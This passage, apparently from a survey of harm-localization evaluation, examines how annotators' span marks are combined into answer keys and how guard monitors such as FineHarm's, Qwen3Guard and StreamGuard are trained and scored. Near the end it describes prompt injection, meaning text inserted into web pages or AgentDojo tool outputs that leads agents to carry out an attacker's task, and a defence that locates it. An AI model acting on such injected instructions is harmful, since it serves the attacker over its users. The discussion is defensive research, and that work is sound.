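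Only one person from each group saw each text, so we can't tell how closely two young Black annotators, or two older White ones, would have matched. Some of the differences between groups could therefore be ordinary differences between individuals. The error bars show how the average changes when the researchers pair the groups' highlights differently, but not how it would change with other annotators. Li and colleagues' finding that demographic traits explained little of the variation in harm ratings is another reason to be cautious about attributing these differences to demographics.

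The choice of annotators affects system scores. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared the words that 16 language models relied on with the words highlighted by each of six annotator groups. The average F1 was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best and worst match among the groups averaged 0.054, almost a fifth of the average score. Some gap would appear by chance with any six sets of highlights. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's highlights, so balanced accuracy on whole-text labels would not have revealed the differences.

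### From comments to prompts

Nearly all of these agreement figures come from comments and posts, and the group comparison comes from reviews and questions. None measures agreement on harmful spans in prompts to an AI system. The figures apply to harm localization only if people disagree about requests much as they do about insults, and there are reasons to doubt that.

Harmful requests tend to need longer spans than insults do, which would raise agreement on prompts because small boundary differences reduce F1 less. Two eight-word spans that start one word apart have an F1 of 0.88, while two neighbouring single words have an F1 of zero. Mixed prompts would lower agreement because they give annotators several tasks to consider, and a dispute over a whole task, such as C's restaurant booking, affects many words at once. Agreement would also be lower on the address clause, which contains no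 word that a rater could recognise as toxic, unlike the swearing in a code review.

Annotators may disagree most about whether a prompt contains any harm, before they mark a span. ToxiSpanSE and TRuST measured span agreement on texts that somebody had already labelled toxic. In AIMS, people disagreed about whether there was any harm in roughly a fifth of the borderline prompts. If two annotators each find harm in half of a set of such prompts, with a kappa of 0.55, both mark a span in about 39% of the prompts and only one does in another 22%. If their spans are all of similar length and match perfectly whenever both mark one, their pooled F1 is 0.78. If the spans in those shared prompts agree only about as well as ToxiSpanSE's, with an F1 of 0.8, the pooled F1 falls to 0.62.

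Both 0.8 and 0.62 would accurately describe these annotators' agreement. Dataset documentation that reports only one figure should state which prompts that figure covers and whether annotators could leave a prompt unmarked.

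## Turning several annotators' marks into one answer key

A, B and C each marked the birthday request differently, but most scoring methods need a single answer key. Researchers usually create one by majority vote, in which a word is included if more than half of the annotators marked it. The words "her new address" get three votes, the rest of the address clause gets two, and the restaurant booking gets one. The key is therefore the whole address clause, words 8 to 15, which is the same as A's marking.

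If a second narrow annotator replaces C and marks "her new address" as B did, the rest of the clause has only A's vote, so the key shrinks to words 10 to 12. A system that marks words 8 to 15 then falls from an F1 of 1.0 to 0.55, although neither the system nor the request has changed. C had marked a longer span than A, and C's vote had kept A's full clause in the key.

The number of annotators also affects which words a strict majority vote puts in the key. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of marking a certain word. The word enters the key 65% of the time with three annotators, but only 48% of the time with four, because three of the four must now mark it. With seven, it enters 71% of the time. Adding a fourth annotator can therefore shorten the keys even if everyone marks as before.

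Voting word by word can also produce an empty key when every annotator found harm. In the version of the request that asks where the ex took her photos, the three annotators might each mark a different phrase. No word would then have two votes, so the key would be empty. Under the all-or-nothing rule for empty keys, a system that gave any of their three answers would score 0.

### Toxic Spans: a vote on every character

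Toxic Spans, the SemEval competition of January 2021, applied majority voting to thousands of comments. They came from Civil Comments, a start-up that had readers moderate one another's comments on news sites. After it shut down in 2017, its founders and researchers from Google Jigsaw released more than two million comments. Crowd workers rated these, and a majority of at least three raters judged about 30,000 toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues then had new raters mark spans in comments from this subset and released 10,629 comments, 2,000 of them as the test set.

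The instructions told raters that most earlier annotators had judged the comment toxic, and asked which parts were responsible. Raters either highlighted those parts or ticked a box. The organisers wanted seven raters per post, but the number ranged from three to seven in the test set and from two to seven in the rest.

On a first sample of 35 posts, the average character-level kappa between pairs of raters was 0.61. On later samples of up to 1,000 posts it was always above 0.55, which the organisers considered reasonably high for such a subjective task. The answer key included each character that a majority of the post's raters had highlighted, and each unbroken run of these characters became a span. A system's score was its character-level F1 averaged over posts. If a post's key was empty, the system got 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything.

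Ninety-one teams submitted valid predictions.

| System | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Winning team | 70.83 |
| Second team | 70.77 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| List of 119 words | 64.98 |
| Random choice for each character | 12.22 |

The scores of the first two teams differ by the equivalent of 1.2 posts out of 2,000. Because some answer keys are empty, a system that never marked anything would have scored 19.7, beating the random baseline.

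*HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes both the word list and the winning system, which combined three language models by a vote on each character. The list contains the 119 words that fell inside a toxic span in more than half of their appearances in the training data. Marking every occurrence of these words, regardless of context, scored within six points of the winning system and had slightly higher average precision (76.7% against 75.0%). Two existing lists of abusive words, with 551 and 2,989 entries, scored only 33.07 and 50.98.

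The short list probably did well partly because most toxic spans in the training data are single words, and common insults such as "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. Voting would also favour such words, because nearly every rater recognises them, while raters disagree more about longer phrases that depend on context. The published score doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Either way, a system could score 65 against this key without any of the understanding of context needed for the birthday request.

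### Faulty labels and empty keys

Competing teams reported three kinds of fault in the labels: toxic words left unmarked, harmless words marked as toxic, and words marked in one place but not elsewhere in the same post. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* cites a comment that calls people liars and thugs, but in which the only marked text is "r one th", from the phrase "for one thing". The team says such examples are not extremely common. Zhu and colleagues repaired partly labelled words in their training data, but no team could repair the test key.

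Careless highlighting explains some fragments, and voting can create others. If two raters mean to mark "for one thing", but one highlights "r one thing" and the other highlights "for one th", the vote keeps only the text they share, "r one th". That span combines both slips and matches neither rater's highlight.

Many teams also found that their systems did very badly on posts with an empty key. Pavlopoulos and colleagues write that it isn't obvious why these posts are so common, and that the method of combining annotations may have contributed. One such post reads "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." A dispute over boundaries is unlikely to explain its empty key, since anyone who highlighted the insult would probably have included "trash". At least half of the raters must have left that word unmarked, perhaps because they instead ticked the box for a comment that is toxic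 throughout. If three of seven raters highlight "trash" and the other four tick that box, the key is empty even though all seven found the comment toxic.

An experiment by the UTNLP team suggests how much these empty keys affect scores. One of its models had an F1 of about 0.61, which rose to 0.81 when the team supplied the correct label for each post as a whole. The 20-point gain nearly equals the share of test posts with an empty key, so it may come from those posts if the labels show which posts have a marked span. Only about three points separated the winning team from the median, so predicting whether the vote leaves a post's key empty could matter far more than placing boundaries well.

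### Other ways to combine the marks

Instead of taking a majority vote, researchers can keep every word that anyone marked (the union) or only the words that everyone marked (the intersection). For A, B and C, the union is C's marking and the intersection is B's. Researchers can also treat each annotator's marking as a separate key and take a system's best or average score across the keys. The table shows how four systems would score on the birthday request under each rule.

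| Rule | Address clause (8–15) | "her new address" (10–12) | Clause and booking (8–20) | Whole request (1–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Union | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Intersection | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Best match with one annotator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Average over annotators | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The union of the annotators' marks makes sense if missing a harm is much worse than withholding harmless help, but one careless annotator can add a harmless request to it, such as one for a birthday poem. The intersection contains only the words that every annotator marked, so one annotator who marks nothing empties it. The lengths of both depend heavily on the number of annotators, since each additional person can only lengthen the union or shorten the intersection.

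Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used the best-match rule, with IoU instead of F1, while developing a system to find false statements in chatbot answers. They chose it because their annotators had agreed poorly. The rule gives full credit to every defensible marking of the birthday request, but it also gives 0.79 to a system that marks the whole request, because C's generous marking covers most of it. Averaging over annotators reduces that score to 0.54, but no system can then get a perfect score when annotators disagree.

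*Adjudication* replaces the calculation with a discussion or a ruling. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a dataset of false statements inserted into model outputs, two native speakers of each language labelled every item independently, then discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus. Those labels apply to whole items, but ToxiSpanSE's raters settled their differences over spans in much the same way. A discussion can produce a better answer than a vote. A, B and C might settle on the address clause plus "nearby", which none of them marked at first. But the result may also depend on who argues most stubbornly, and readers can't tell that the raters disagreed unless the researchers publish the original marks beside the final key.

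Some statistical methods infer the labels from a model of the annotators. A typical model gives more weight to annotators whose labels tend to match everyone else's. This helps if the outlier is careless, but if the outlier is C, who consistently considers what a request is for, the model may treat a minority view as unreliability. Artstein (2017) reviews work on these methods and recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject an annotation scheme.

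The best method depends on how much of the disagreement is noise. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that annotators in four different language tasks gave inconsistent answers when they labelled the same items again. A vote among several people works well against this noise because independent errors tend to cancel out. When annotators have stable differences of opinion, however, a vote only selects the most popular one. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues estimate how consistent annotators are with themselves to separate stable opinions from noise before scoring a classifier. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, criticises the usual practice of treating variation as noise, since it assumes that a single ground truth exists.

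### Keeping the shares: Mu-SHROOM

Researchers can avoid choosing between annotators by recording the share who marked each word. For the birthday request, these shares are the same four means that HateXplain's method produces, from 1 for "her new address" down to 0 for the words nobody marked. A system then has to predict which words are disputed as well as which are harmful.

Mu-SHROOM, a competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), covered hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content in a language model's output, in 14 languages. At least three annotators marked each answer. Each stretch of text then had a "soft" label, the share of annotators who marked it, and a "hard" label, which recorded whether a majority did.

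The organisers scored hard labels by character-level IoU. For soft labels, they used Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which the system and the annotators rank the characters. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. A system that ranked the four groups of words in the birthday request in the same order as the annotators, but gave them probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, would score 1 even though those probabilities are far from the annotators' shares.

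When we count words instead of characters, a system that outputs A's marking has a correlation of 0.88 with the shares, compared with 0.86 for C's marking and 0.64 for B's. The gap between A's and C's markings has almost disappeared because C's extra words have some support, so the correlation does not treat them as plain errors. This may penalize those words too little for a developer who cares about the restaurant booking.

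The two metrics also rank systems differently, so which system counts as better depends on the choice of answer key. Huang and colleagues imitated a group of annotators by combining five systems and using the share of them that marked each piece of text as the predicted probability. The combination improved the correlation by about 5% on average across the languages but generally lowered IoU by about the same amount.

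Annotators' agreement on the test set, measured by the intersection over union (IoU) of their marks, ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, object that IoU ignores text that nobody marked and doesn't extend well to more than two annotators. They also found that, for a single factual error in the Chinese data, some annotators highlight only the main noun, others the noun phrase and others the whole sentence. In one case, the majority label covers only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer".

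Liu and colleagues had 40 people correct the Chinese answers instead of highlighting them, and treated every deletion as a mark. This method found more errors than the original highlighting and produced higher agreement, averaging 79.6% per token without correction for chance. Annotators of harmful requests could do something similar by making the smallest edit that leaves a request acceptable. They would at least see what remains of the request, though C would presumably still delete the booking.

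Shares preserve more information than a vote, but they don't record who marked what. A share of 1/3 could reflect C's considered opinion or someone's accidental mark. Shares also don't show whether the same person marked two disputed phrases together, which matters when the harm lies in their combination. Publishing every annotator's marks takes little extra work and lets other researchers apply any of these rules.

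### Does agreement limit accuracy?

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) reject the idea, common among researchers, that agreement between annotators is the highest accuracy a system can reach. They quote six papers that assert it. The usual reasoning is that a computer can't be expected to find the right answer more often than people can agree on it. Gale, Church and Yarowsky, in one of the quoted papers, make the subtler point that our ability to measure performance depends on our ability to get reliable judgements from people. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor the professional search service they used could find a source that established the limit.

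The birthday request shows why a system can score higher against a combined key than annotators score against one another. A, B and C have an average F1 of 0.56 with one another but 0.77 against the majority key. The key is a compromise, so B and C are each closer to it than to each other. A system that learned to predict the key would score 1.0.

The annotators' score of 0.77 is inflated because each of them helped to choose the key. If we score each annotator against a majority key made from the other two, which keeps only the words both marked, the average falls to 0.49. "Human accuracy" on the same request could therefore be reported as 0.49, 0.56 or 0.77, and a system with an F1 of 0.65 would appear more accurate than humans by the first two figures.

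Disagreement limits a system's average score against the individual annotators. For the birthday request, the highest possible average F1 with A, B and C is 0.77, and a system can reach it only by marking exactly the address clause. This limit is well above the annotators' agreement of 0.56.

Boguslav and Cohen found six papers, most on biomedical subjects, reporting 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. These results show that agreement is not a strict limit on system scores, but they give little indication of how often systems exceed it, because Boguslav and Cohen were looking for exceptions.

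Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to explain how a system can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators gave items yes-or-no labels. Both followed the same rule, which set only the probability of a "yes", so their labels were partly random. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items. A simple model learned from these labels and then labelled 100 new items, as did both annotators. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 with each other was 0.58.

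The model agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other because it was consistent. If two people each independently mark a certain word 80% of the time, they agree with each other in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, but a system that always marks the word agrees with each of them in 80%.

Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes". This increased the model's advantage, because the model learned a threshold between theirs. They also made the annotators more consistent and hid from the model one of the two variables the annotators used. Across 27 combinations of these conditions, the model fell short of the annotators' agreement only once, when the hidden variable was most important and the annotators were very consistent and had the same threshold. The researchers chose these conditions, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often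 real systems exceed annotators' agreement.

The exception matters for harm localization because a system that fails to notice that "her" refers to an ex is missing something that all the annotators use, and would probably score below their agreement. On Mu-SHROOM, the best single system that Huang and colleagues tested in English had an IoU of 0.61, above the annotators' agreement of 0.49, while their best in Italian had 0.79, below the annotators' 0.87.

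People may still believe that annotator agreement caps system performance because agreement does predict performance. The correlation was 0.48 in the simulations and 0.51 in the published results that Boguslav and Cohen collected. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to expect low scores, but not to stop improving a system once it matches the annotators.

A score above human agreement does not show that a system is better than people at the task, either. Huang and colleagues labelled Mu-SHROOM's English validation set themselves and had an average IoU of 0.43 against the key. Their best system had 0.57, and they describe their approach as better than human. But they had tuned that system's instructions on the validation data, using IoU. They also suggest that they scored poorly partly because they may have followed different guidelines and did not have the exact reference texts. The system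 was better than they were at predicting what the organisers' annotators would mark, but that does not mean it found more of the false statements.

*Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (Kofler et al., 2022) defines the ceiling more defensibly, as the point beyond which matching the reference labels more closely no longer makes a model more useful in practice. For the birthday request, a system might reach that point once it reliably finds the address clause. Learning whether these annotators would include "from these photos" in the marked span would raise its score without helping any user.

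*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against annotators' combined labels can be a lower bound on true accuracy. Any such bound needs assumptions about the annotators' errors. If the annotators all make the same mistake and a system learns it from them, the system's measured accuracy will be higher than its true accuracy. The argument also requires a true label, and C's restaurant booking may not have one.

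### Which comparisons survive

Noisy labels do less damage to comparisons between systems than to the scores themselves, provided the errors are random. Suppose a fraction *e* of the word labels in a key are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the systems. A system that labels a share *a* of the words correctly will then have an expected measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

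If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a true gap of five points between two systems shrinks to four, but the better system still comes first on average. Gaps in F1 don't shrink by exactly this proportion, but random errors tend to affect competing systems' scores in similar ways.

Differences in marking style are more dangerous. If most annotators mark narrowly, a system that does the same will have an advantage on prompt after prompt, and a larger test set won't fix that. When one system marks "her new address" and another marks the whole clause, which one scores higher depends largely on the annotators' habits. But a system that marks "a birthday poem" scores lower than both, whichever of A, B and C made the key.

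Researchers can test this by re-scoring systems with resampled annotators. For the birthday request, we draw three annotators at random from A, B and C, allowing repeats, and take a majority vote. There are 27 equally likely draws.

| Resulting key | Draws | F1, address clause | F1, "her new address" | F1, clause and booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 8–15 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Words 10–12 | 7 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
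| Words 8–20 | 7 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The address clause beats "her new address" in 20 of the 27 draws, or 74%. That is too few to call it the better answer with any confidence, even though it scores 45 points higher on the original key. "A birthday poem" comes last in every draw.

On a full dataset, researchers would rebuild every key in this way, score all the systems against the same new keys, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. They should resample annotators rather than individual marks, because someone who marks narrowly on one prompt probably does so on others. They should also resample the prompts, since a system's lead may depend on which ones are in the test set. Mu-SHROOM's organisers recalculated agreement for random subsets of their annotators, and researchers could do the same for system rankings.

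The individual marks for Toxic Spans are public, so anyone who has the teams' predictions could run this test. The winner's lead of 0.06 points over the second team would almost certainly not survive it. Its lead of nearly six points over the word list is more likely to survive, but that is still uncertain because a fifth of the keys are empty and a single rater's vote might fill some of them.

Resampling can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators share. In the version where the ex sent the photos as a puzzle, every sample drawn from A, B and C's marks would still include her address.

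## Labels produced by rules, models or construction

Having several people mark every text is slow and expensive, and their marks may disagree. Some researchers instead get location labels by applying a rule that picks out words by their grammar, having language models choose the words, or building each text from parts whose labels they already know. The table shows an answer key that each method could produce for the birthday request, and its F1 score against the three annotators' markings.

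| Method | Key for the birthday request | F1 with A | F1 with B | F1 with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence | "Write", "birthday", "poem", "ex", "work", "new", "address", "photos", "book", "restaurant" | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Model: everything from the word where the text turns unsafe | "address from these photos, and book a restaurant nearby" | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
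| Construction: the clause taken from a harmful source | "work out her new address from these photos" | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

A system that matched one of these keys perfectly would have an F1 below 0.5 against either of the others. Nobody could detect this problem from low annotator agreement, because no two people marked the same text.

### FineHarm's part-of-speech rule

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a monitor that reads a chatbot's response as it appears and stops it once it turns harmful. They needed a label for every word of the response, so they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs. The words in the prompts aren't labeled, so FineHarm can't measure how well a system locates harm in a prompt.

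The researchers started with about 43,600 responses already labelled harmful or benign as a whole. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each sentence. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response only if it had none. Within harmful sentences, they labelled "notional" words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and function words (such as prepositions) as benign.

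They reasoned that harmful intent correlates more strongly with notional words. That is plausible, but harmless intent also correlates more strongly with them. In the birthday request, "poem" and "restaurant" are nouns just as "address" is. The rule doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless words within a sentence, so it marks all three tasks.

Sentence labels work better when each task has its own sentences. One prompt in FineHarm asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for hacking into someone's email and a breakfast recipe. The response deals with these requests one after another, so sentence labels are enough to separate the hacking steps from the recipe.

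The filtering step removed many of the difficult cases. Of 29,564 benign responses, 16,245 remained. If the filter accounts for the whole reduction, the model had found a harmful sentence in 45% of the responses labelled benign. This may be partly because its instructions were to flag "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones. A test set drawn from the remaining responses leaves out those on which the two sets of labels conflicted, so a monitor will probably score higher on it than on ordinary responses.

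Li, Sheng and colleagues first tried two other methods. In one, they ran each harmful response through a safety-trained model and its uncensored counterpart, and marked the tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two. In the other, they told GPT-4o-mini to make the response benign by deleting words, and marked whatever it deleted. They examined the results by hand and concluded that neither method gave reasonable labels, but they don't report how many responses they examined or how often each method went wrong.

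The deletion method's poor results may be due to its instructions rather than the method itself. The method is to find the fewest words whose removal makes the text safe, which is close to annotator B's approach. But the worked examples in the instructions also delete words from harmless sentences. One deletes the last word of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request". A model that followed this example would mark harmless words in refusals.

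The researchers also trained the same monitor on each set of labels. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on harmful and benign responses, was 0.90 with the probability method, 0.93 with deletion and 0.98 with the part-of-speech rule. These scores measure how well the monitor classifies whole responses, so a set of labels could produce the highest score without marking the right words.

The paper reports no human check of the final word labels and acknowledges that the rule may miss more complex kinds of harm. It reports that the monitor mostly stops responses at verbs and nouns, and presents this as a sign that FineHarm is a good starting point for training. This is weak evidence, because a monitor trained on these labels would mostly stop at verbs and nouns even if the rule were wrong.

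The paper's headline result, a macro F1 above 0.95 after seeing 18% of a response on average, also concerns whole responses. The monitor calls a response harmful once it has flagged a set number of tokens, four in the main results, so a benign response with three wrongly flagged tokens counts as fully correct. When one flagged token was enough, precision was about 0.84 and recall about 0.99, which implies that the monitor flagged at least one token in roughly 15% of the benign responses. Each of those responses would score zero under the Toxic Spans rule for empty keys.

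Other work on such monitors uses the same kind of score. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which tests FineHarm's monitor alongside others, counts a response as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point, so a monitor that triggers on the wrong sentence of a harmful response is still scored as correct.

### The point where a response turns unsafe

Qwen3Guard, the guard with the "controversial" label, also has a version that checks a response token by token. To train it, the developers used other models to find where each harmful response first becomes unsafe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

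The developers cut the response off at each token and had several language models continue it from there. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete responses then rated the continued responses. A token passed this first test if at least 85% of them were rated unsafe or controversial. They say this threshold agreed well with human safety annotations in pilot experiments, but they give no figures.

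The first test alone can place the boundary too early, because models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless openings. The developers therefore had another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the text up to that token without predicting what would follow. The first token that passed both tests became the boundary. The developers gave that token and all later ones the response's label and counted the earlier ones as safe.

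These labels mark where harmful content starts but not where it ends. That suits a monitor that stops a response, since nobody will see the rest, but it doesn't suit a mixed request. In FineHarm's four-task example, the breakfast recipe comes after the hacking steps, so this method would label the recipe unsafe. If we applied the method to the birthday request, it would label the booking harmful only because the user mentioned it last. For prompts, Qwen3Guard's developers instead train the monitor on a single judgement at the final token.

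The developers did compare the trained monitor with human judgement. Annotators picked the first sentence in which a response becomes unsafe or controversial. The developers used sentences because annotators agree poorly about individual tokens. They discarded samples with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that also contained a model's reasoning. In nearly 86% of the ordinary responses, the first token the monitor flagged was in the sentence the annotators picked.

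This checks the training labels only indirectly, because it tests the monitor that learned from them. It also leaves out the disputed cases. If the developers discarded a fifth of the original samples, and the monitor would have matched any one annotator's sentence on half of those, its hit rate on the full set would be 79%. The report doesn't give the number of samples they discarded.

A bigger problem is that the annotated sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 responses, according to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), which used them for its own tests. A program that flagged the opening words of every response would therefore beat the monitor's 86%, though it would be useless in practice because it would also flag every safe response. Only about 73 of the 813 responses test whether a monitor can find harm that starts later in the text, as it often does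 in a mixed prompt.

### Doing without exact boundaries

Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor, StreamGuard, without boundary labels. It estimates how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. To create the training data, they cut responses off at various points and had four language models write four continuations of each partial response. The average harm score of the 16 results became the label that the monitor learned to predict. StreamGuard can assign a high risk to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions have appeared, whereas a monitor trained to find the boundary might still call the text safe.

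The table compares StreamGuard with the Qwen3Guard monitor of the same size, in the strict setting that treats controversial text as unsafe. The first five rows cover the 813 unsafe responses, and the last row covers a separate set of safe responses that resemble unsafe ones.

| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.5 | 95.9 |
| Recall | 95.1% | 92.1% |
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
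| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Safe responses stopped | 4.5% | 4.6% |

"On time" means at or before the end of the sentence the annotators chose, so stopping too early carries no penalty. A monitor that stopped everything at the first opportunity would get a perfect score in the first five rows. The last row shows that StreamGuard didn't get its lead that way. Its lead in stopping on time is still small, at about 22 responses.

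A monitor can improve its timing score by raising more false alarms. A version of StreamGuard trained on the highest of the continuations' harm scores, instead of the average, stopped 95.1% of unsafe responses on time but also stopped 6.8% of safe ones.

StreamGuard still depends on labels from models, because Qwen3Guard scored the continuations. The estimated risk also depends partly on how the models that produced the continuations tend to write. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of unsafe responses on time with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, but only 85.9% with continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone.

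Estimating risk makes good sense for stopping a response, and it removes a boundary that people struggle to agree on, but it doesn't help locate harm in a prompt. A risk estimate that rises at "my ex" might be a reasonable warning about the birthday request, but it wouldn't show which task a model should decline.

### How closely models match human annotators

A more direct approach is to give a language model the annotators' guidelines and have it mark the spans. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared six models with people at finding errors in texts written from data (such as weather reports), translation errors, and propaganda techniques in news articles. Overall, the models agreed only moderately with the human annotators, but they made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less.

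In a preliminary test on 84 texts, removing the detailed guidelines lowered F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers had Llama reason before answering, it marked 0.8 spans per text instead of 2.4, and its F1 fell to 0.09. It often left an error unmarked after producing an argument against marking it. A model labelling the birthday request could likewise leave the harmful part unmarked after reasoning that the photos might be a puzzle.

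Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, provide a useful human baseline because part of their data has three independent rounds of human annotation. They counted any two spans that shared at least one character as a match. Even by that lenient standard, the F1 between human rounds was only 0.51, and the F1 between the four models and the human rounds was 0.39 to 0.44.

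| Errors compared | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |

Most of the models scored close to the human figure on major errors but far below it on minor ones. If the same pattern holds for harm, a model could label explicit threats about as well as a person does but label subtler requests poorly.

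Models also have trouble reporting where a span is. At least 80% of the character positions they gave didn't match the words they had quoted. Almaghout and colleagues corrected this by searching the text for the quoted words and using the first match. This can select the wrong span when a mixed prompt repeats those words. If a user asks for flowers to be sent to "her new address" and later asks how to break in at "her new address", the first match is in the harmless request.

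Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Span Annotation*, avoided the problem by having models copy out the whole text with tags around the spans. They tested eight models on 100 texts from each of five datasets covering medicine, finance, emotions and personal information. Under exact matching, the average F1 was 23.1% when the models received only the label names, 32.2% when they also received definitions, and 33.5% with three worked examples added.

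The researchers conclude that the models fail mainly by missing spans, and that they usually get the boundaries right when they find one, because a more relaxed score was less than three points higher on average. But for spans shorter than 100 characters, the relaxed score allows an error of only one character at each end, so a model that started A's clause at "out" instead of "work" would be marked wrong under both scores. In the paper's example, a model should have marked only the number of patients in a group but also marked the words after it. The small gap between the two scores rules out slips of a character or two, but not disagreements about which words belong in the span.

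Newer models would probably do better in all three studies. Even so, a high score against one model's labels mainly shows that a system agrees with that model. Two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, such as missing harmful requests that contain no alarming words, and each shared mistake would be scored as correct.

### When people correct a model's draft

Many projects compromise by having a model draft the labels and people correct them. This saves time, but the draft may influence the reviewers. REMEDy also has model-drafted labels.

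Almaghout and colleagues summarise two 2025 experiments on translation errors. In one, by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators with AI help marked 1.6 spans per passage, while those working alone marked 0.5. The annotators with AI help were also more consistent with one another. In the other, by Riley and colleagues, people who revised a model's marks found errors they would otherwise have missed and finished up to 12% faster.

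Drafts clearly change what annotators mark. The change may be an improvement, since a draft can point out spans that tired annotators would overlook. But the threefold increase in marked spans could also come from annotators accepting doubtful suggestions because rejecting them takes effort. Greater consistency is compatible with both explanations, because annotators who start from the same draft will end up with similar marks even if they hardly read it.

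Suppose A and B both receive C's marking of the birthday request as a draft. Each thinks it is rather long but not clearly wrong, and leaves it unchanged. Their F1 with each other rises from 0.55 to 1.0, so the dataset's documentation would show perfect agreement, but the answer key now includes a restaurant booking that neither would have marked without the draft.

Designers could measure this influence by having some reviewers of a prompt start from B's three-word draft, some from C's thirteen-word draft and some from no draft. If the drafts have no influence, the final marks should be similar in all three groups. If people who started from the long draft finish with longer spans, the difference shows how much of the key comes from the model. Adding a few deliberately wrong marks would also show how often reviewers catch a bad suggestion. Both tests need only a small sample of prompts,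 and without them a claim that people reviewed the labels is hard to evaluate.

### Joining texts whose labels are known

Researchers who build a prompt by joining a harmful text to a harmless one know exactly where the harmful text starts and ends, so they don't need to mark spans. This is true of Chu and colleagues' prompts, which pair a harmless task with harmful material.

The most detailed results for this kind of key come from a neighbouring problem. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that finds instructions an outsider has inserted into text that a model is processing, such as a web page. In its main benchmark, the inserted text and the surrounding text each come from one of seven ordinary language tasks, such as correcting grammar or detecting spam, and the answer key is the inserted text.

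They scored the defence by word-level precision and recall, similarity of meaning, and ROUGE-L, an F1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Precision and recall were between 0.95 and 1.00, and ROUGE-L was between 0.94 and 0.98. Methods that look for the segments with the most influence on the model's response had a ROUGE-L of only 0.21 to 0.78, so the task isn't trivial.

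Scores were lower on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools and the inserted text is in a tool's output. The last two columns show how successfully the inserted text made the agent carry out the attacker's task, before and after the researchers removed the text the defence had marked.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | Success before removal | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
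| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

In the Slack setting, the defence missed more than a quarter of the inserted words, but removing the words it found worked about as well as in the travel setting, where it missed only 6%. Jia and colleagues explain that the defence had found the parts that mattered. Similarly, B's three words cover the parts that matter in the birthday request.

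As in Schouten and colleagues' ToxicOracle setting, all these scores assume that somebody has already established that the text contains something to find.

When researchers build a prompt by joining texts, the answer key records where they made each join, so no careful person would dispute its location. The researchers still need a small convention for the words that connect the texts. Jia and colleagues count these words as part of the insertion. Someone who built the birthday request from three separate requests would likewise have to decide whether "and" belongs to the booking.

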